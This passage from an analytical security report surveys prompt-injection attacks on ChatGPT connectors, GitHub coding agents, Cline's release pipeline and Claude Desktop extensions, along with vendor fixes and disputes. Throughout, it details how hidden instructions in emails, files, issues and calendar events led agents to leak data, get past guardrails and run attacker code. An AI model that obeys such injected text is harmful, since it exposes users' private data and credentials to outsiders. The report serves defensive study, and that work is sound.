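The upload doesn't involve a connector. A careful user might connect only a private Drive folder that outsiders can't add files to, and still be attacked through a document that arrived some other way. People regularly upload documents that others wrote, often to avoid reading them in full. Zenity Labs also warns that an employee could plant instructions in many of a company's documents and wait for colleagues to upload one.

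The researchers' first attempt to get the keys out failed because OpenAI checked the address of each image before ChatGPT displayed it, and the check rejected their server. They then used an image on a large cloud storage service, which passed the check and gave them a log of every request, including the keys. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, the check accepted a reputable host that an outsider could use for their own purposes.

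Some accounts overstate the AgentFlayer demonstration. Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the company's overview of its attacks on several products, claims that researchers could hijack ChatGPT with just an email address and steal data from Google Drive "without user input", but in the detailed post, the victim has to upload a file. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) classifies the event as one in which ChatGPT was exploited "to cause harm". However, its summary, labeled "AI generated", describes a demonstration by security researchers, and Zenity Labs reports no theft from real users.

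Zenity Labs gives no date for a fix. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger writes that OpenAI strengthened its check on web addresses around August 2025, which stopped attacks he had presented. He doesn't mention AgentFlayer, but the change may well have stopped it too.

### ShadowLeak: when opening a web page becomes an exit

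Security teams can in principle watch for leaks through a browser, because the request leaves from the user's computer. They could not watch for ShadowLeak this way. The security company Radware reported it to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, before Zenity's publication, but the details were published only on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

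Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. The user has connected Gmail, allowed web search, and asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The mailbox contains a genuine HR message with the employee's name and home address. It also contains an email from the attacker, with instructions that the user may not be able to see. Deep Research reads both messages, then opens a web page on the attacker's server with the employee's details in the URL.

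Nothing appears on the user's screen, and the request comes from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's network monitoring can't detect it. Radware also found no limits on these addresses comparable to OpenAI's check on images.

The attack shows why "read-only" is a misleading description of an assistant with web access. Most people would think of opening a web page as reading, but each request also sends a little text to a server, which the attacker can choose. Deep Research could therefore leak data without permission to send an email or edit a file, and a user who refuses every such permission may still be at risk.

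Radware needed several attempts to develop ShadowLeak. Deep Research refused plain requests to send out personal data, and it also refused when the email presented them as the user's own wishes. The researchers got further when they made the task look like an authorized company procedure and disguised the data before it was sent. They claim the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

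OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces most of the same email and reports a lower success rate, 50%, in tests with the user request from Radware's example. Neither company says how many tests it ran. The two figures could both be right, since Radware had several versions of the email and ChatGPT may have changed between the two sets of tests. Even 50% is a high rate for an attack that requires only one email. The number of recipients who ever ran Deep Research on their mailbox with web search switched on probably limited the attack more than the success rate did.

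OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews attacks on AI agents, notes that ShadowLeak was "not evidence of a public victim campaign". The lack of known victims is a little less reassuring than for EchoLeak, because a ShadowLeak victim would have had almost no way to notice. OpenAI was in the best position to check for victims, since the requests left from its own systems.

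### A calendar invitation that led to the inbox

ShadowLeak used the Gmail connector as both its entry point and its target. Radware argued that the same method would work with Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, GitHub and others, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

Eito Miyamura, the founder of the security company EdisonWatch, had already demonstrated an attack that crossed from one ChatGPT connector to another. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* dates his post to September 12, 2025, about a month after OpenAI introduced its own connectors for Google's services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes how the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the victim asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help them prepare for the day, it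 reads the invitation, searches the inbox for sensitive information, and emails it to the attacker.

The victim doesn't need to accept the invitation, but it has to be on their calendar. Google's setting for known senders, described in the previous section, would therefore stop some strangers from using this method.

The demonstrated attack required ChatGPT's support for the Model Context Protocol, which was then available only in developer mode, and it required the user to approve ChatGPT's actions manually. Miyamura argued that people tire of approval requests and will "click approve, approve, approve". That is plausible, but he gave no data on how often it happens, and his company sells tools to monitor assistants. EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI because it considered the weakness well known and common to many assistants, so there was no specific fix to announce.

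Sending data out by email gave the user a chance to refuse in this case, but in ShadowLeak, Deep Research loaded the attacker's web page without asking. If a product asks for confirmation only before actions that sound dangerous, such as sending email, a permission that sounds harmless, such as loading web pages, can therefore be more useful to an attacker.

### ZombieAgent: a small leak from fixed addresses

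OpenAI responded to this kind of leak by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address from an email exactly as written but could not add a name or password to it. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware researchers got around this rule in September 2025.

The attack gave ChatGPT a set of ready-made web addresses and used the choice between them as a code. No address contained private data, and ChatGPT didn't change any of them, but the attacker's server could work out the data from which ones ChatGPT requested. One choice among *N* addresses can convey up to log₂ *N* bits of information. A choice between two conveys a single yes or no, and a choice among 32 conveys five bits, about enough for a letter of the alphabet. This is slower than copying a paragraph into an address, so it suits short secrets, such as passwords or names, better than whole documents.

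The attacker could plant the instructions in a file that the user uploaded or in an email, where they took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers. Radware reported the flaw on September 26 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed or describe any use of the flaw outside its own tests.

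### Why OpenAI's rule on connectors and memory failed

ZombieAgent also exposed a gap between ChatGPT's connectors and its memory, where an attacker's instructions can persist from one chat to the next. Radware describes two rules that OpenAI had adopted to prevent attacks through memory:

- Once a chat had used a connector, ChatGPT could not use memory in that chat.
- ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that was stored in memory.

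The first rule makes sense if the danger comes from a connector. Reading a malicious email switches memory off, so the email can't save instructions to memory or make ChatGPT look up and leak what it remembers about the user.

But the rule did not apply in the opposite order. A chat could use memory first and a connector afterwards. Radware combined this gap with an uploaded file:

1. The user uploads a file that contains hidden instructions. An uploaded file doesn't count as a connector, so memory remains available, and ChatGPT saves an instruction to read a particular email whenever the user sends a message.
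2. The user later starts a new chat. ChatGPT reads its memory, which the rule allows because the chat hasn't used a connector yet.
3. ChatGPT follows the saved instruction and opens the attacker's email through the Gmail connector. The rule allows this too, because memory came first.
4. The email supplies the web addresses and the instructions for leaking data. The addresses aren't stored in memory, so the second rule doesn't block them.

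The rules permitted each step, yet the result was what they were supposed to prevent. The first rule treated connectors as the source of danger and memory as the thing to protect. Once the attacker's text was in memory, memory became the source of danger and the connectors needed protection. The order makes little difference to an attacker, because either way saved memories and text from a connector end up in the same context, and the model can act on both together.

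A rule that also applies only within one chat has a further problem, because memory carries over to later chats. Under such a rule, the new conversation at step 2 would have counted as clean, even though it began with text an attacker had written.

OpenAI could have blocked both orders by prohibiting any chat from using memory and connectors together. But memory is on by default, and users would have had to give it up whenever they wanted ChatGPT to read their email. This may be why OpenAI chose a narrower rule, though it hasn't said so. The ban would also have left step 1 open. To close it, ChatGPT would need to treat uploaded files as cautiously as emails and record where each saved instruction came from.

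Radware used the gap to make the leak persist across chats. It separately showed how addresses taken from an inbox could help the attack spread to other people.

### Which crossings the researchers demonstrated

Radware argues that any service connected to ChatGPT could both deliver hidden instructions and supply data to steal, though the published demonstrations support a narrower claim. If Radware is right, each new connector would give attackers another way in and more data to steal.

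| Demonstration | Where the instructions were | Where the private data came from | Crossing between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Copilot's context, including material from its search | Shown, within a single search |
| AgentFlayer | Uploaded file | Google Drive | Shown for Drive, inferred for other connectors |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail | Gmail | Inferred |
| Calendar invitation | Calendar | Email inbox | Shown, with the user's approval |
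| ZombieAgent | Gmail or uploaded file | Mainly Gmail | Shown from file to memory to Gmail, inferred for other connectors |

The evidence is stronger for the first half of Radware's argument. Emails, files and calendar invitations have all carried attacks successfully, and the model receives each of them as text, so a support ticket or chat message could probably carry one too.

The second half depends more on the product. The assistant must have a tool that can find the data, a token that permits the search, and a way to send the data out that still works at that point in the chat. Vendors can also treat some combinations differently, as OpenAI did, imperfectly, with connectors and memory. Given AgentFlayer, a similar attack is likely to work on SharePoint or OneDrive, because those services also hold searchable files. But an attack across a particular pair of apps, such as from a Jira ticket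 to an Outlook mailbox, is only a reasonable prediction until someone tests it.

### Closing the exit channel

Researchers had warned about leaks through web addresses long before ChatGPT had connectors. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, but the company showed little interest in fixing it. Microsoft restricted the loading of images in Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI added its first check for such leaks in December 2023, but not in all of its apps, including those for iPhone and Mac.

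OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter approach. OpenAI now runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, OpenAI's software prompts the model to try another site or shows the user a warning.

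This rule is better than a list of trusted sites, which OpenAI says fails partly because a trusted site may redirect a visitor elsewhere. EchoLeak and AgentFlayer both used hosts that had passed such a check. Under the new rule, the host's reputation doesn't matter. An address containing someone's password is very unlikely to have been public before the conversation, so ChatGPT won't open it without asking the user.

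The rule should also have blocked Radware's ready-made addresses unless the crawler had already found them. OpenAI doesn't mention ZombieAgent, so it is unclear whether this was the December fix. The rule also doesn't stop every leak of this kind. Embrace The Red warns that an attacker could build a code from pages already in the index, and OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this possibility. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should refuse to visit the same address repeatedly in one session, which would make the code harder to use.

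OpenAI designed Safe Url, its check on web addresses, for cases in which an attack has already manipulated the model. OpenAI says that most attacks fail earlier because the model refuses, but that systems that try to recognize malicious text usually miss the most developed attacks. That is a good argument for checking what the model sends out as well as what it reads. Looking up whether an address is already public is also simpler than judging whether a plausible email is deceptive.

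Attackers can also get private data out without using web addresses. The calendar attack on ChatGPT sent it by email, and Miggo's attack on Gemini put it in the description of a calendar event. The app in which the user reads the answer can also leak data. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Telegram and Slack load previews of links in messages. If an assistant posts a link that contains private data, the preview can send the data to the attacker before anyone clicks.

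Similar flaws continued to appear in 2026. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in a Claude web tool designed to prevent such leaks. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a flaw that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by the time it published the notice.

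## Coding agents: from a public issue to private repositories and software releases

A coding agent is an assistant that reads and changes software. Many work through GitHub, a site where developers keep each project's files in a public or private repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code with a pull request. A developer's account often has access to both kinds of repository, so a single GitHub connector can let the agent read both a stranger's text and private code.

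Several of the ChatGPT attacks crossed from one source to another, such as from a calendar to an inbox. On GitHub, an attacker can reach private data through the same connector that delivered the instructions.

### From an issue to a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, and GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones containing personal information. The attack had five steps:

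1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository. It reads like a suggestion to give the project's author more recognition, and asks for details from the author's other repositories.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. Claude calls a GitHub tool to fetch them, and the attacker's text enters the context.
4. Claude follows the instructions and uses the same server to read the private repositories.
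5. Claude opens a pull request in the public repository that contains what it found, where anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

GitHub was the entry connector, the target connector and the exit channel, as the calendar was in Miggo's attack on Gemini. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The Model Context Protocol's barriers between servers were irrelevant because the attack pivoted between two of the server's own tools, and those barriers don't separate the public and private parts of one account.

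### How the token's scope set the reach

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server could open the private repositories because it works with the user's account. The user's access token covered those repositories, so GitHub allowed the requests. With a token limited to the Pac-Man repository, step 4 would have failed even if Claude had followed every instruction.

The number of connectors would therefore have been a poor measure of the danger. The attack required only the GitHub connector, through which the attacker could read everything the token covered. Removing an unrelated connector, such as a calendar, would not have reduced that access.

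Splitting the access between two narrow tokens wouldn't necessarily help. If the same session can use one token for the public repository and another for the private ones, the host will attach whichever token fits each call. All the tokens in a session together set the limit on what an attack can reach.

Claude needed write access as well as read access, because it leaked the data by publishing a pull request. A read-only token would have blocked that route. But an assistant that can also open web pages may still be able to leak data through them, as ShadowLeak showed.

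Coding agents sometimes publish private material without any attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the security company Glow Labs found such leaks at more than 300 organizations. Developers had asked their agents to prove that a fix to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some posted their screenshots in public repositories instead. At one large manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and filled it with images of a customer's billing records. The agents had permission both to see private material and to publish, and nothing in that permission prevented them from publishing what they saw.

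### The dispute over where the fault lay

Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but also says the server's code has no flaw. It blames the architecture and argues that GitHub alone can't fix the problem by changing the server.

Others blamed the user's token. In a Hacker News thread, *GitHub MCP exploited*, one commenter argued that people should expect a model to do anything its credential permits, and noted that GitHub already offers tokens limited to a single repository. Such a token would have contained this attack. But a developer who works on ten repositories would have to switch tokens between tasks or use one token for all ten, which is much more convenient.

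The user could also have stopped the attack in the client, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack if they check each action carefully, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". The confirmation request would have been a fairly good clue here, because a user who had asked about issues in a game's public repository would have seen a request to read a private one.

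The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then very new, and it followed a fairly simple injection in the demonstration. Invariant Labs argues that no general training can teach a model the rules of every organization. A model can't infer from the text alone that a user is happy to discuss one repository in public but not another.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that an agent may use only one repository per session. This would have blocked step 4 regardless of the token's permissions. The company overstates its case when it claims that the rule preserves full functionality within authorized boundaries, because the rule would also stop a developer from updating two related projects in one conversation. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, but the rule doesn't depend on its product.

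No single component malfunctioned in the demonstration, but the token is still the best place for a user to start making changes, because GitHub enforces the token's scope whether or not the model detects an attack.

### What GitHub changed

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the tool calls that its remote MCP server makes in public repositories and blocking any that contain secrets such as passwords or keys (GitHub, 2025). This makes it harder to steal credentials, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because the leaked information was a salary and some travel plans.

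GitHub (2025) made broader changes that December. By default, it now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. Users can also choose exactly which tools to load. GitHub presented this option mainly as a way to save space in the context, but leaving out the tools that write to repositories also removes one way for an attacker to get data out.

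The change most relevant to the demonstration is lockdown mode, which stops the agent from reading content in public repositories written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code directly). The attacker lacked that access, so with the mode on, Claude would have received an error instead of the malicious issue. But the mode is optional, and it has a serious drawback for public projects. Outsiders write most bug reports, and the agent can't help sort those reports when the mode is on.

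Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a flaw in lockdown mode itself, which affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the server on installations shared by several users. The server used the first user's credentials to check who had push access, even when someone else made the request, so it could misclassify content as safe or unsafe.

### GitLost: an agent that nobody had to ask

GitHub's own agents later proved vulnerable to a similar attack. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team write instructions in plain language for an agent that starts automatically when something happens in a repository. *GitLost* (Levi, Noma Security, July 2026) tested a workflow that read an issue once it was assigned and posted a reply. The agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

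Levi opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi found through repeated testing that a small change of wording got past them.

In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask about issues. Here the issue triggered the agent, and nobody was watching to refuse a tool call. Levi says that an attacker needs no credentials. This is true of credentials for the victim's organization, but opening an issue requires an ordinary GitHub account.

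The organization's configuration again determined how far the attack could spread. Without read access to other repositories, the agent could still have posted an inappropriate reply, but it would have had no private file to include.

### Cline: from an issue title to release credentials

On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of the open-source coding agent Cline on npm, a registry where developers get software packages. The attack probably began with an issue that another agent, Claude, was handling for the Cline project.

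Cline's maintainers had added Claude on December 21, 2025, to sort incoming issues. It ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. In the company's own account, Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, confirms that any GitHub user could start this job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to Cline's release credentials:

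1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title, which the job inserts into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs a software package that the title tells it to install. The package runs the attacker's code during installation, before Claude can inspect it.
3. That code floods the project's cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, until GitHub deletes the genuine files. It then puts altered ones in their place.
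4. Overnight, another job loads the altered files while preparing a test version of Cline. This job holds the credentials for publishing, and the attacker's code steals them.

The first job's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. A risk estimate based on those permissions would have missed the danger, because Claude's shell access let the attacker alter files that a more powerful job trusted.

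The credentials for overnight test releases could also be used to publish ordinary releases. Two of the stores that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher, and on npm both kinds of release used the same package. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the credentials could skip Cline's process and publish directly to the stores.

### What the evidence establishes about Cline

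Khan reproduced only the first two steps, using a copy of the repository and his own API key, and they worked in every attempt. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its credentials, though he had used the cache technique successfully in other projects. He reported the flaw on January 1, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes.

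By then, someone else had probably used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on January 28, with a title that closely followed tests Khan had left in a public repository. Khan noticed that Cline's overnight jobs had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that suggested a poisoned cache. On February 10, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and he forwarded the information to Cline.

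Cline replied that it had replaced all of its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. Six days later, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

Bargury attributes the whole attack to the account that opened the issue. The copied title is strong evidence that the account's owner attempted the attack, but weaker evidence that the same person published the package three weeks later. Bargury also dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared. If Khan's explanation is right, the attacker had to wait for the overnight job, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so the theft came at least 22 hours later. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Someone certainly obtained and misused the token, and they probably got it through the malicious issue.

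The unauthorized version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. It was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines is unknown, because one machine can download a package several times, automated systems also download packages, and a company may install many copies from one download. Rizwan gives no figure for machines either. Some machines clearly were affected, and Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* relays Microsoft's observation of a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

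Anyone checking the registry's records could have spotted the problem sooner. Likhith found that Cline's automated pipeline had published earlier releases with cryptographic proof of their origin, but someone had published 2.3.0 manually without it. npm accepted the release because the old token was still valid, and monitoring by Likhith's company flagged it after 14 minutes. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens for npm.

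Opinions differ on how serious the incident was. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates it low, and Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is not malicious. Bargury thinks the severity could hardly be higher. Likhith warns that OpenClaw can run commands and read credentials on the machine where it is installed, but he reports no case of the attacker using it to do so. The low rating is reasonable for the harm users suffered, but it does not reflect what the attacker could have done, since the same token would have let them publish a package that stole passwords.

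### Credentials as a way beyond the connectors

In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the attacker could reach whatever the user's token covered, but only while the agent was following the attacker's instructions. At Cline, the attacker obtained a credential for a separate system and no longer needed Claude. Removing the agent on February 9 did not lock the attacker out, because only revoking the right token could do that.

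Once an attacker steals a credential, an attack on an assistant becomes ordinary lateral movement. The scope of the assistant's own token limits the attacker's reach only if the assistant can't find a more powerful credential or, as happened at Cline, influence a program that has one.

Several other cases from 2026 show that coding agents often have access to credentials. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes an attack on Codespaces, a service for writing code in the browser. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. Instructions hidden in the issue could then make Copilot send a repository token to the attacker. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

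In April, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University had extracted keys or tokens from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. GitHub's agent removed secrets from the environment in which commands ran, scanned output for credentials, and restricted network connections. The researchers got past all three protections because the secrets were still available elsewhere on the machine and, once encoded, could be sent out in an ordinary update to the repository.

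The best controlled evidence comes from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which ran attacks in real GitHub Actions jobs, using temporary repositories, instead of simulating the agent's tools. This mattered because GitHub's standard download step creates a file containing the job's token, and one attack depended on that file. An agent with shell access could read the file and post the token in a comment. A one-line setting that keeps the token out of the file reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six without affecting any of five normal review tasks.

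Many projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Isbarov and colleagues also found that an outsider could add or change this file in a pull request, and the agent would load it as guidance from the project's owners before reviewing the rest of the proposal. Of the nine models tested, seven followed the instructions in both of the attacks that used such a file, though most ignored the same instructions in the pull request's description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, but the researchers ran each attack only five times, and five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%.

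These configurations are common. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 34,000 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although some may not accept text from strangers. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found over 100 public repositories with setups similar to ones it had successfully attacked.

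### How often attackers try this on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden instructions to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. More than half addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted issues. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's setup.

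When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. This result supports GitHub's decision to filter hidden text by default, at least against the attacks now in circulation.

The count covers attempts rather than successful thefts, and it omits instructions in plain view. The search would have missed the issue that Bargury recovered from the Cline repository, because its instructions were in the title.

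## Claude Desktop: from a calendar event to code on the user's computer

At Cline, an agent's access to a command line let an attacker run code inside an automated GitHub job. Users of Claude Desktop can give Claude similar access to their own computers. On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code when it had this access.

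### Connectors that run on the user's own computer

A Gmail or Google Drive connector works with an online account, and its token's scope limits what it can do there. A desktop extension is an MCP server that runs on the user's computer. Installing a local server used to require developer tools and hand-edited configuration files, so Anthropic introduced desktop extensions, which pack everything into one file that the user installs with a few clicks.

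LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* contrasts these extensions with browser extensions. A Chrome extension runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer. A desktop extension runs with the user's full rights, so it can read files, run commands, use stored credentials and change system settings. It needs no access token for any of this, so narrowing a token's scope can't limit what it does.

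Those rights belong to the extension's program, and Claude can use only the tools that the program offers. LayerX used Desktop Commander, which can read and write files and start other programs. Its page in Anthropic's connector directory advertises "full command-line superpowers". An extension that could only read PDFs would be of little use to an attacker. An assistant that can edit its own settings can also give itself more access.

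### From the event to the command line

LayerX describes the attack as follows:

1. An event called "Task Management" is on the user's calendar. Its text contains two plain instructions, to download some code from a public repository and to run its build file.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it for me."
3. Claude reads the event through the calendar connector.
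4. Claude uses Desktop Commander to carry out both instructions, and the attacker's code runs with the user's rights.

The researchers did not hide or disguise the instructions. As with Gemini, the user's invitation settings determine whether a stranger could add such an event to the calendar. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click", although the user has to make the request in step 2. It also calls the attack reliable, but doesn't say how many times it ran the test or which Claude model it used.

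After step 4, the attacker no longer needs Claude. The program can search the computer for saved passwords and send them out over its own internet connection, so checking the web addresses that Claude opens would not stop it. It can also keep running after the user closes the conversation.

### Why neither connector is at fault alone

LayerX traces the problem to Claude's ability to pass data from a "low-risk connector", the calendar, to a high-risk one that can run code. The calendar is low-risk in terms of what Claude can do with it, but it is a riskier entry point for an attacker than Desktop Commander because other people can write to it.

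If the user had connected only the calendar, the same event might have made Claude delete or reveal some meetings, but Claude would have had no tool for running the code. With only Desktop Commander installed, Claude could have run the code but would not have seen the event. Desktop Commander still carries some risk by itself because it can also read files, and a downloaded file might contain instructions. Connecting the calendar lets an attacker send Claude instructions without the user downloading anything.

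Both connectors also stayed within their permissions. Geordie AI, a company that works on the governance of AI agents, points out in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* that the calendar connector uses permissions granted through Google, while Desktop Commander uses those of the person logged in to the computer. No new approval is required when text from one connector leads to an action in the other. A reviewer who examined either connector separately would have found that it worked as advertised.

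Some security advice already covers combinations of capabilities. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* quotes Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro on a rule that an agent should have at most two of four capabilities: communicating externally, accessing sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long term. The rule is harder to apply to a command line, which alone can provide at least three of these, so under a strict reading Desktop Commander would break it even before the user connected a calendar.

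### What the user delegated

LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood "take care of it" as a request to sort out scheduling conflicts, and that Claude was wrong to treat it as permission to run code. But the event contained two tasks, described as tasks in its title, and no scheduling conflict. A programmer who keeps a to-do list in the calendar might use the same words and expect Claude to do the tasks.

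This makes the case different from most of the attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT. When a user asked ChatGPT for a summary and it searched Google Drive for keys, it clearly did something the user hadn't asked for. Here, on one plausible reading of the request, Claude did what the user asked, because the user had left the choice of task to whoever wrote the event and Claude carried out that person's choice.

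Even so, someone who asks for help with a calendar has probably not agreed to run any program that a stranger names. A sensible employee would at least check who had created the event and ask before installing anything. Claude's mistake was to assume too much authority from the user's vague request, when a short question would have clarified what they wanted.

Vague requests also make attacks harder to detect. A common defense is to check whether an action matches what the user asked for, but almost any task in the event could match "take care of it". According to Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode to Prevent Mass File Deletions*, Anthropic warned in March 2026 that ambiguous requests could let risky actions through its automated check. LayerX reports no test with a narrower request, such as "What is on my calendar tomorrow?", so its finding doesn't show that the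 attack would have worked without such a broad request.

### What the score and the figures count

LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of security flaws. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that he assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the scale. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* notes that LayerX gave no catalogue number for the flaw. EchoLeak had a catalogue number and separate scores from Microsoft and a US government database.

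Under version 3.0, a flaw that requires any action by the user can score at most 9.6, so a 10 is correct only if an everyday request to Claude doesn't count as an action. Geordie AI counts it as one and also considers the setup that the attack requires. It suggests a score between 7.6 and 8.0, which still indicates a serious flaw, but doesn't show its calculation. It contrasts the case with Log4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker run code by sending a single request, without any user action.

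The score measures how bad an attack could be, and says nothing about how many people are exposed. For that, LayerX gives two figures, more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but doesn't explain how it counted either. Infosecurity Magazine takes the first to mean active users of desktop extensions. Most of them may not have been open to this attack, because it required the user to have:

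- connected Google Calendar, which, according to Geordie AI, is off until the user enables it and signs in
- separately installed Desktop Commander or another extension that can run commands
- allowed that extension's tools to run without asking

Nobody has published the number of users who met all three conditions. Counting only calendar users would be too narrow, because an email connector could probably bring in the same text. All 50 extensions may run with the user's full rights, but LayerX doesn't say how many give Claude a tool for running commands.

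The third condition may be fairly common among people who use command-line tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Claude Desktop has a broader audience, so its share could be quite different.

### Who answers for a combination that the user assembled

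Anthropic declined to fix the flaw and told LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model." It described the extensions as a local development tool and said the attack required a user who had intentionally installed the connectors and "granted permission to run them without prompts." The company added in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* that the security boundary depends on the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing controls. It advised the same caution as with any third-party software.

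The Decoder, citing LayerX, gives another reason: a fix would limit how freely Claude can combine tools. Anthropic did not make this argument in its statements to the press.

LayerX's report stresses that no confirmation appeared and doesn't mention the user's permission settings. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because Claude Desktop normally asked before each tool call but let users choose "always allow". LayerX also argues that data should pass from a calendar to a local connector with such powers only if the user has given informed consent at least once. Anthropic's position is, in effect, that the user had already consented.

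The two companies disagree mainly about what the user consented to. Permission applies to a tool, regardless of where the instruction to use it came from. Anthropic now lets organizations set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but no setting allows commands the user asks for while requiring approval for those prompted by a calendar event. A user who chooses "Always allow" for Desktop Commander therefore accepts its use in combination with every other connector, including those they add months later. Claude may also use Desktop Commander without the user mentioning it, since it can bring in a connected app whenever it seems relevant.

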